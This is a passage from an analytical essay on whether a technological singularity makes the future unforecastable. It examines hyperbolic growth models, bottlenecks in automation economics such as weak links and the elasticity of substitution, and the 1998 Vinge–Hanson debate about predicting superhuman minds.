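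Modis's premise that each growth process has a ceiling therefore doesn't establish that the whole series has one, and Kurzweil's cascade doesn't show that another successor will arrive in time. Either conclusion would require evidence about the technologies that might come next, which a curve fitted to the earlier ones can't provide.

### Cities that have to keep innovating

A model of cities takes successive resets as its starting point. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, assume that a city of N people produces resources in proportion to N^β. Each resident uses up an amount R per year, and whatever is left pays for growth at a cost of E per additional resident. This gives

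dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N,

where Y0 is a constant.

The exponent β works much like p in the power law. When β is 1, the city grows exponentially. When β is above 1, its size reaches infinity in finite time, unless it starts out too small to maintain itself and collapses. When β is below 1, the city follows an S-curve to a maximum size, as growing animals do. Bettencourt and colleagues compared hundreds of cities and found exponents of about 0.8 for infrastructure such as road surface, but 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents in the United States. With an exponent of 1.12, a city twice as large pays about 2.2 times as much in wages.

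Resources are limited, so the population can't become infinite. In the model, a city that doesn't change runs short of resources, stagnates and eventually collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the model's constants, which starts a new growth curve with a later blow-up date. But the time until that date is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the city's population, so a larger city has less time before it needs another innovation. With β = 1.1 and 20 years for a new resident to become productive, a city of one million has about 50 years, a city of ten million about 40, and a city of 100 million about 32.

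These intervals shrink slowly, but if each cycle multiplied the population by ten and lasted until just before the blow-up date, infinitely many innovations would still have to fit into about 240 years. The resets only postpone the blow-up, as with the recalculated milestones of Bellina and colleagues. If a major innovation always takes some minimum time, as seems likely, the city will eventually need the next one before it can be ready.

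Bettencourt and colleagues found that New York's population went through successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, separated by brief slowdowns, and that an exponent of 1.09 fitted the timing well. But the city has grown very little since 1950, from 7.9 million people to 8.8 million in 2020, although its suburbs grew faster.

Another problem is that the model's exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, whereas the growth equation requires knowing how one city's output changes as it grows. For instance, large cities might pay higher wages because productive firms choose to locate there, in which case a small city would not necessarily become as productive by growing. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) rejects the inference from differences between cities to the growth of a single city.

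Even if the inference were sound, the blow-up would depend on the exact formula. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers a version in which the advantage of size grows with the logarithm of the population instead of a small power of it. The population then grows as a double exponential, as under Kurzweil's A log A law, and has no blow-up date. Growth rates rise with size in both versions, and the paper adds that real cities grow in more complicated ways than either equation describes.

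The model predicts either a new cycle of growth or a collapse after each deadline. To know which, a forecaster would have to find out whether the city has a suitable innovation ready.

### Forecasting beyond the threshold

A model with a ceiling gives a value for every date, including dates after the uncapped curve would have reached infinity. With K = 1,000, a forecaster who measures the starting value 1% too high will predict 982 at t = 10, when the true value is 184. By t = 10.2 both values have reached 1,000 and the error has practically disappeared, so the capped model is hard to forecast with only for a short time around the transition. On the uncapped hyperbola, the same mistake leaves the forecaster with no prediction after t = 9.9.

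Forecasting beyond the transition depends on knowing the ceiling, K. If the forecaster assumes that K is 10,000 when it is 1,000, the predicted halfway date is almost perfect, but every later forecast is ten times too high. Data from before the transition will rarely reveal the mistake, so the evidence for K has to come from outside the curve.

Some ceilings follow from definitions. The share of people who use the internet can't exceed 100%, and this limit holds even though the fitted limit of 72% has failed. Others follow from physics. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If all our energy came from that sunlight, we could use at most 8,500 times as much as now, however fast consumption had grown before.

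A physical limit of this kind is only an upper bound, and growth may stop far below it. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several levels at which AI might stop improving. The most distant are the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Limits on resources could come sooner. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion to others would be slow and would increase the available resources only as the cube of time. Progress could stop earlier still if silicon chips or neural networks become as good as they can be, if useful training data run out, or if some weakness in the AI that started the process holds it back.

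Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the highest of these limits and then describe the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. Such descriptions would be badly wrong if growth stopped at a lower limit. Different explosions could also end at different levels. He adds that a hyperbola could be a good model over an enormous range of capability before any ceiling took effect, even if growth through that range took only a short time.

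Estimates of the ceiling can differ enormously. Modis reports that Kurzweil expects computing power eventually to reach 10^50 operations per second or more. Modis expects it to fall short of that by a factor of at least 10^25, mainly because people won't want so much. This reason is weak, since AI companies have so far bought as much computing power as they could get. Neither estimate would help much in forecasting the decades after a rapid transition, because both are far above anything in use today.

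Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions would bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shape long before it reached infinity, as they usually do in finite systems. They say it is unknown when this would happen in AI research. Studying the nearer limits, such as the supply of useful data or the remaining room for better chips, would therefore improve forecasts more than a better estimate of the blow-up date. If researchers could show that progress would stop at a hundred times the present level, we could say quite a lot about life after the transition, even if we were unsure when it would come.

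## Bottlenecks that keep growth finite

Even if computing power or AI capability did reach infinity, total output could stay finite, because production also needs other things. Suppose a bakery's output Y depends on its mixing capacity A and on an oven whose capacity stays fixed at 1, according to

Y = 2A/(1 + A).

When A is 1, output Y is also 1. Raising A to 10 increases Y to 1.82, and raising A to 100 increases it to 1.98. Y never passes 2, however large A becomes.

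Now suppose A follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches infinity at t = 10. The formula then gives Y = 1/(1 − 0.05t) until t = 10, when output reaches 2 and stays there. This curve is also a hyperbola, but it would reach infinity at t = 20. A forecaster with perfect records of output up to t = 9.9 would find that the hyperbola fits exactly and predict infinite output at t = 20, even though growth will stop at t = 10. The inference from curve to unforeseeable future would therefore fail at its second step, although its first step would be sound.

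### How easily one input replaces another

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. For two equally weighted inputs, one of them fixed at 1, the standard formula is

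Y = (½·A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ = 0.5, the formula describes the bakery. With σ = 2, it becomes (1 + √A)²/4, and as σ approaches 1, it tends to √A.

| A | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

When σ is above 1, the fixed input is useful, but output could continue without it. When σ is below 1, the fixed input sets a ceiling on output. If that input grows by 1% a year, so does the ceiling.

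The value of σ also determines whether spending shifts toward A or away from it. As A grows from 1 to 100, its owners' share of the bakery's income falls from 50% to 1% if σ = 0.5, because mixing becomes so cheap. If σ = 2, their share rises from 50% to 91%.

### When automation leads to a blow-up

In 2017, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI. In their basic model, production consists of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. People can do any of them, while capital (machines and software) can do only the automated ones. Growth depends on how far automation goes.

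| What capital can do | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of tasks | limited by the remaining tasks |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks more each year | exponential |
| All production, with fixed technology | exponential, without extra workers |
| All production, with steadily improving technology | double exponential, no blow-up |
| All research, if knowledge makes discovery easier | blow-up |

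In the second case, suppose the share of tasks needing people shrinks by 1% a year. People concentrate on fewer tasks, so more labour goes into each. With σ = 0.5, this raises output per person by 2% a year in the long run. Automating twice as fast would double the growth rate, but growth would still be exponential. This could explain why growth has been fairly steady during a century of automation.

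If capital alone produces output, output is proportional to capital, and reinvesting a fixed share of output makes both grow exponentially. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind. If technology also improves at a constant rate, each unit of capital produces more every year, and output grows double-exponentially.

A blow-up requires research to be automated too. Suppose capital K produces new knowledge at the rate K·A^θ, where A is now the stock of knowledge and θ is positive if existing knowledge makes discovery easier. If people and capital produce goods together with σ = 1, the economy reaches infinity in finite time for any θ above 0. This is the condition θ + β > 1 from Johansen and Sornette's model, with β = 1.

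The blow-up depends on that choice of σ. If σ were below 1 and knowledge only made workers more productive, output could never exceed a fixed multiple of capital. Capital would then grow at most exponentially, so there would be no blow-up for any θ up to 1. The sign of θ is also uncertain, because ideas seem to get harder to find.

Aghion and colleagues connect the role of hard tasks to William Baumol's "cost disease". As productivity rises in some industries, their products get cheaper, and a growing share of spending goes to industries where productivity has hardly risen. Growth in the whole economy then depends increasingly on these slow industries. If productivity in just one essential task has a limit, output stays finite, even if machines become infinitely productive at everything else.

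### Weak links in numbers

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to measure how much such tasks matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call them weak links. They begin by asking how much richer we would be if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

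(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With s and σ both equal to 0.5, this gives the bakery's factor of 2.

| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 5% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, even infinite cognitive work is worth less than 15 years of ordinary 2% growth. But the calculation holds all other work fixed. If the people who had done cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs, output would rise further. The last row shows how much the result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for an economy anything like that.

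The history of computing supports a low value. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. This is good evidence that computing alone is a poor substitute for everything else, but weaker evidence about AI, which might take over the other tasks as well.

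Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines taking over new tasks. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the tasks they already did. Varying σ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves this figure from 57% to 134%. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, but this lower bound would fall to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate.

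Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines everywhere improve at the pace measured for private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. (Their January draft put this gain at 19%.) In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

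The strength of the feedback, Φ, works much like the growth exponent p, in that growth blows up if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second, so only the second blows up. By the paper's approximate formula, Φ passes 1 when people lose about 1.75% of their remaining tasks to machines each year. The first version starts at 1.7%, and ChatGPT's estimates are much too imprecise to distinguish the two rates.

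For the second version, the formula for the blow-up date of a power law, 1/((p − 1)g), gives

1/(1.06 × 0.042) ≈ 23 years.

The simulation takes about 40 years, because the last weak links take time to automate.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the slow version. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In the slow version, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from output data over that period which one was coming.

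### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier warning signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He reasoned that rapid progress in computing could cause an explosion if information substitutes easily for other inputs, with σ above 1. Economic statistics should then show several trends:

- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate.
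- The amount of capital per unit of output rises.
- Capital receives a growing share of income.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- Consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Most of the indicators were not trending toward it. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were rising, but so slowly that the economy would need about a century or more to reach it.

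The first of these two trends continues in newer data. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American private business at 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. If the share kept rising at its 2000 to 2023 pace, it would reach 100% around 2170. Meanwhile, growth in world output has not accelerated.

A steady capital share is less reassuring than Nordhaus's test implies. In the central case of Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, capital's share stays close to 37% while income grows toward infinity. Automating more tasks raises the share, but falling machine prices offset the increase. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition. How quickly machines take over people's remaining tasks would be a better warning sign if anyone could measure it well.

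### Sectors that speed one another up

Bottlenecks look less serious if progress in one sector helps remove them in others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector raise the productivity of research elsewhere, as better chips do for software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

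A forecaster who measures only the returns to AI software research can wrongly rule out an explosion, because progress in software and chips can feed back on each other. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency leads, through further research, to another 0.7 doublings in software and 0.4 in chips, and that each doubling in chips leads to 0.7 in chips and 0.4 in software. If only software improved, one doubling would lead to a total of only about 3.3 (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …). With both sectors improving, one doubling in each leads to 1.1 more in each, then 1.21, and so on without end.

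In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, and most of the dispute is about whether it will. The faster version of Jones and Tonetti's model also reaches a singularity, but decades later, because it automates the remaining tasks at the pace of the computer industry. A minimum generation time for chips and factories would rule out a literal infinity.

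In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor replies to Jones more directly, arguing that the low elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This agrees with Jones and Tonetti's mathematics, in which full automation makes output proportional to capital. The disagreement is about dates. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The evidence offered is mainly AI's rapid improvement at cognitive tasks, plus some promising work on robot dexterity. That is thin support for expecting robots to soon rewire old houses or look after confused patients, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades. Bayesian Investor also expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030, so removing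 the human bottleneck would not make output infinite.

### Limits from power, chips and finance

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn such limits into conditions that rule out a blow-up. They bound the growth of AI capability I by a product:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t).

Here Φ(I), which is unrelated to Jones and Tonetti's Φ, describes how much existing capability helps further improvement. The factor φ(t) is the rate at which the hardware can process information, and it is determined by the scarcest of electrical power, memory bandwidth and data connections. The power limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. Real chips need far more energy per bit, so they operate far below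 this limit.

A limit on power does not by itself prevent a blow-up. If φ is constant and Φ(I) is I², the bound is the squared law, and cutting power to a tenth would only make the blow-up take ten times as long. Capability must stay finite if Φ grows no faster than linearly with I, but this is an assumption about AI research that measuring power cannot confirm.

| Claim by Jafari and colleagues | Status |
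|---|---|
| Feedback that stays above a power law with p > 1 causes a blow-up | proved |
| A finite processing rate and at most proportional feedback prevent one | proved |
| Feedback is at most proportional | assumed |
| Each bit processed adds at most a fixed amount, before feedback | assumed |
| Computing power grows no faster than capital in the long run | proof sketch, assuming rising chip prices and installation costs |
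| Capital grows at most exponentially | proof sketch, assuming limits on borrowing and profits |

The first two results are versions of the integral test from earlier sections. For chips, the framework compares the growth of AI companies' capital with the growth of chip production. If capital grows by 40% a year and chip production by 20%, a 1% increase in capital brings at most about 0.5% more computing power, ignoring better chip designs. Extra money then does less to speed up AI.

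The financial limit is the least convincing. It caps borrowing at a fixed multiple of capital and assumes that profits grow more slowly than capital. But output in the same model also depends on AI capability, so a surge in capability could raise profits far beyond what one would expect from the companies' capital.

The framework also contains errors. One of its two formulas for the latest possible blow-up date gives a negative time. In one case study, capital reaches infinity at a finite date. Jafari and colleagues conclude that capability still stays finite if its feedback is at most proportional, but their own inequality implies that capability reaches infinity by the same date. They also fit no data, so the paper is more useful as a list of things to measure than as evidence that a blow-up is impossible.

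### From one component to the whole

A forecaster who finds a blow-up curve in AI capability or computing power therefore cannot extend it to the economy without separate evidence. The forecaster would need to know how well the growing input replaces the others, which bottleneck tasks remain and how fast they are disappearing. This extra gap in the second step of the inference remains even if the component's curve holds until its blow-up date.

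The economy can change enormously even when total output grows slowly. Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards despite the cost disease. Weak links may also increase the danger from AI even as they limit the benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that damaging a single link can be very costly, and gives the example of someone using a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system.

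A bottleneck can make the total easier to forecast after the component has grown enormously. In the bakery, output is 1.998 if mixing capacity A is a thousand and 2.000 if it is a million, so a thousandfold error in A barely changes the forecast. The forecast is much more sensitive to the oven, because an oven capacity of 1.5 instead of 1 would raise the ceiling on output from 2 to 3.

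## The argument that minds smarter than ours make the future unforecastable

A forecaster can calculate the bakery's output because mixers and ovens don't make plans. Vinge was concerned with a future shaped by minds that plan better than any person. In his 1993 essay, he expected such minds to come from computers, from large networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from improvements to the human brain.

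He compared the arrival of smarter minds to the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one from lower animals to humans. He said he had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after their arrival.

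Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the problem first, because they try to describe in detail what technology might do. They had once set their most fantastic civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". This shows how hard such stories are to write. Forecasting may be easier because a forecaster can leave out the details, just as a novelist can say that a character composed the greatest symphony of the century without being able to write the score.

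This argument does not require growth to reach infinity in finite time. In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "Verticality" for extremely rapid progress, and Vinge replied that such progress was just a plausible side effect of superhuman intelligence.

### The argument in three steps

In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of Vinge's claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The general argument is:

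1. To predict what a mind will do, one must be at least as capable as that mind.
2. After a certain date, minds more capable than any person will shape events.
3. Therefore, no person can predict events after that date.

The conclusion is too broad, because the premises cover only events that depend on what these minds decide. Astronomers predict that a total solar eclipse will cross southern England in September 2090, and no mind, however capable, is likely to prevent it. But if these minds influenced nearly everything people do, the premises could still cover most of politics, business and science.

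The second premise is also hard to reconcile with the first. Anyone who says that superhuman minds will shape events is predicting that they will act on the world, instead of ignoring it or doing only what people ask. If nobody could predict anything about such minds, nobody could know whether the second premise was true. Vinge's argument therefore needs a weaker first premise, which allows some general predictions about them but rules out detailed ones.

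### An event horizon is not a singularity

Many writers compare the arrival of superhuman minds to a black hole. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, correctly distinguishes the event horizon at the edge of a black hole from the singularity at its centre. He quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. But when Brand turns to technology, he moves the failure of prediction to the edge, describing people who treat events decades away as unknowable and placing those events beyond an "event horizon".

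In general relativity, the equations still apply inside a black hole's horizon. Physicists can therefore calculate that anyone who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would reach the singularity within about 70 seconds of crossing the horizon. People outside could never check this prediction, because no signal from inside would reach them. Hawking also pointed out that the breakdown of prediction at the singularity does not affect outside observers, since nothing from there can reach them. Superhuman minds, by contrast, would matter to forecasters because they could affect everybody.

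A horizon also hides what lies beyond it from anyone who stays outside, whereas people who lived through the arrival of smarter minds could watch them and revise their forecasts. How much this would help depends on the speed of the transition. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours. Forecasters could learn a great deal during a soft takeoff but very little during a hard one.

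Kurzweil used the black hole to argue the opposite. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that we can draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, and that our powers of abstraction are good enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Physicists can describe the inside of a black hole because they have precise equations tested elsewhere, and nobody has equations like that for minds.

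Vinge explained the word more modestly in the 2005 talk. He said that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He said that what lay beyond the technological singularity would be "intrinsically less knowable" than before. A forecaster can accept this and still make forecasts, but with less confidence.

### Predicting the win without the moves

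Being as capable as someone is not enough to predict what they will do. Kasparov couldn't predict every move of rivals who played as well as he did, and few people can predict what their friends will say at dinner. People can still forecast a great deal about one another, because they can often predict a result without predicting each step that leads to it.

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief is still testable, because he expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

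His second example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot tell which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict that it will arrive at the airport, even without knowing where the trip begins. A model of the solar system, by contrast, has to calculate every intermediate position of the planets to predict where they will end up.

To make this prediction, Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants to get him to the flight, plans well enough to do so, and knows the city. Predicting who will win a game also requires knowing something about the opponent, since two players can't both win.

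For chess, a forecaster can learn how good the players are without being able to play. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. But ratings are based on many earlier games. The first superhuman mind would have no such record of running a company or an economy, though it might have one for smaller tasks.

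Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, describes how a person can become less sure of an agent's exact actions, but more sure of their final result, as the agent gets more intelligent. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win. This contradicts the strong form of the first premise.

### When the forecaster is wrong about the goal

Greater competence improves such a forecast only if the forecaster has identified the goal correctly. In one variant of chess, players try to lose all their pieces. Someone who thought a strong program was playing ordinary chess, when it was playing this variant, would confidently predict the wrong result. If the program were weak, the prediction might at least come true by accident.

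Suppose an outcome will happen only if a certain agent wants it, and a forecaster is 70% sure that the agent does. The probability of the outcome is 35% if the agent achieves half of what it attempts, and 69% if it achieves 99%. Even an infallible agent would raise the probability only to 70%, so past a certain point the forecaster needs better evidence about the agent's goals to make a more confident prediction.

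In 1998 Bostrom was fairly optimistic about getting this evidence. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Because it would be good at getting what it valued, one could predict much about the later world by working out what its creators were likely to value. He imagined a small number of "tracks", each leading to a world arranged according to one set of values. He accepted that a mistake could give the machine values nobody intended, but his argument assumed that its creators would usually avoid this. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats giving a machine the intended values as a hard and unsolved problem. If that is right, we can predict much less about the later world than he hoped in 1998.

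Bostrom also noted that knowing a superintelligence's values might not be enough to predict what it would do. If it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we would still struggle to calculate which physical structures it would build, and we might have no idea what the experiences in them would be like. A goal such as checkmate is much easier to recognise.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) himself points out a further limitation of the chess examples. A novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice's forecast is safe because the program is confined to the game. A mind superior to us in the wider world might achieve its goal by methods we had not thought of. We might correctly predict its success but fail to foresee the side effects, which could matter more to us.

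### Could we understand such minds at all?

The strong form of Vinge's claim met considerable resistance in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before a two-week open debate on a mailing list. Vinge wrote that people usually doubted machines could match human minds at all, but this group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

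One dispute was about whether superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish or insects. In the posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argues that even insects predict some human behaviour in the terms that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well for centuries by living close to people. Finney infers that we might draw simple but correct conclusions about minds far beyond us.

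Insects acquired these habits over many generations because the ones without them were more likely to die. We would have to forecast correctly without that history of selection. The butterfly's habit also works only in routine encounters and doesn't help it anticipate a farmer ploughing up the meadow. If we could predict what superhuman minds will do only as well as insects predict what we will do, we would miss the events that mattered most.

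Hanson's stronger objection, according to Vinge's reply, was that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels in at least a general way, though perhaps slowly. If so, the failure of goldfish to understand us would show little about whether we could understand smarter minds, because goldfish lack abstract thought. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. He still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible.

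As an example of such a view, he suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, but that the mind would have extraordinarily good intuition from vast unconscious processing. We could perhaps understand what it had decided, and even why it wanted the result, without following how it found the method. Its aims would then be easier to forecast than its actions.

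Hanson's objection works better against "unknowable" than against "unpredictable". Many people can follow a proof that they could never have discovered. Similarly, we might understand a superhuman mind's plan if it were explained to us, but we would need that explanation beforehand to make a forecast.

Speed could also make a general understanding of such minds useless for forecasting. Vinge called a mind like ours that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". If it ran a million times as fast, it would have 19,000 years to think in the week we spent studying its last decision. He expected "strong superhumanity" to differ from us more deeply, and suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to any human insight.

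After the first replies, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found it hard to object to his milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson then turned to how quickly change would come. Later in the debate he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans. The complaint is a little unfair, because even the milder phrase implies that our past experience of technical change may be a poor guide. But that is a much weaker claim than saying we can't forecast the future at all.

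### Would smarter minds shape everything?

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford doubted that superhuman minds could leave the rest of us behind. He expected power and equipment failures to interrupt them, and thought they would still depend on other people for physical resources. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure. Another participant, Michael Nielsen, compared humans with bacteria, which people have never dominated. Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans might share the same territory, or that superhumans might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel at higher rates.

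If superhuman minds left most human affairs alone, we could still forecast those affairs in the usual way. But a forecaster would need to know something about what the minds wanted or could do to justify expecting this.

Another reply is that minds smarter than ours already exist. In a post to the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that companies achieve things no single mind could grasp, and gave the example that, as he had heard, no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. In this sense, greater-than-human intelligence already shapes events, yet people still forecast air traffic, prices and profits. Vinge partly agreed, and in 2005 he called humanity as a whole "a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

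Companies are a counterexample to the first premise, but only a weak guide to the future. They consist of people whose motives we share, act at human speed, and have to obey laws that people wrote. We can also compare a company's behaviour with that of thousands of others. A forecaster might have none of these advantages with the first superhuman machine.

### What Vinge was willing to forecast

Vinge did not treat the future as completely unforecastable. In the abstract of his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks whether people can guide events so that they survive. That question makes sense only if people can foresee some effects of their choices. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if such foresight were impossible, nobody would have a reason to steer towards one outcome rather than another. Vinge replied to Hanson that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhuman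 minds would be "a matter of life and death".

He was most specific about the period before the transition, when he expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, true technological unemployment to arrive, and radical ideas to spread ever faster. His range of dates for the transition, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also argued that competition would defeat any attempt to ban the technology, since a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first.

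He also described what people would see if he was wrong. In 1993, he wrote that hardware improvement would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work. By 1998 he had a more precise idea, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in useful results. He took continuing failures of large software projects as a possible sign that this was happening.

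In September 1998, he ranked his scenarios by likelihood, which was a forecast even though he called betting on such things "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff through many small connected devices first. No Singularity at all came second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Slower routes, in which computers extended the abilities of people or of society as a whole, came next.

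Vinge described the period after the transition only in general terms, without dates or a sequence of events. He expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange information much faster than speech. He thought machines of roughly human ability might still fill niches, as animals do in our world, and that humanity might die out. His approach suggests that forecasters lose detail at the transition but can still know something about what kinds of world are possible after it.

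### Popper's argument from future knowledge

An older argument for a similar conclusion does not assume superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history by scientific methods. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot know in advance what we will discover.

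For example, anyone who in 1980 had predicted every line of Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have proved the theorem then. But many mathematicians in 1980 did expect the theorem to be true, and some may well have expected a proof within their lifetimes. Popper's argument rules out predicting the proof itself, but not predicting that the theorem is true or that someone will prove it. He also allowed predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold, such as those economists make.

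Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. By that argument, superhuman minds could not foresee their own discoveries either. Under Vinge's premise, however, the difficulty of forecasting depends on who is doing it, and a superhuman mind might predict us quite well.

Popper's argument also applies at every date, so it doesn't single out the arrival of superhuman minds. At most, forecasts would go out of date faster as discovery sped up. Suppose a forecast remains useful until the stock of knowledge has doubled. If superhuman researchers cut the doubling time from 20 years to 2, forecasts would remain useful for 2 years instead of 20. This would be a great loss, but people could still forecast the near future.

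Vinge's first premise describes a long series of thresholds, one for each skill at which machines overtake people. Machines passed people at arithmetic decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, and neither event made the rest of the world harder to forecast. The future would become unforecastable on a single date only if machines overtook people at many important skills at about the same time. If they did so one skill at a time, forecasts would lose detail gradually.

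### Why a smooth curve and an opaque wall exclude each other

The strong claims of Yudkowsky's three schools conflict most clearly over forecasts for the distant future. His example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. Doubling every two years from 2026 would multiply that number by roughly a hundred billion. If superhuman minds arrived in the meantime, they would have to improve chips at the same pace as human engineers had for the forecast to hold.

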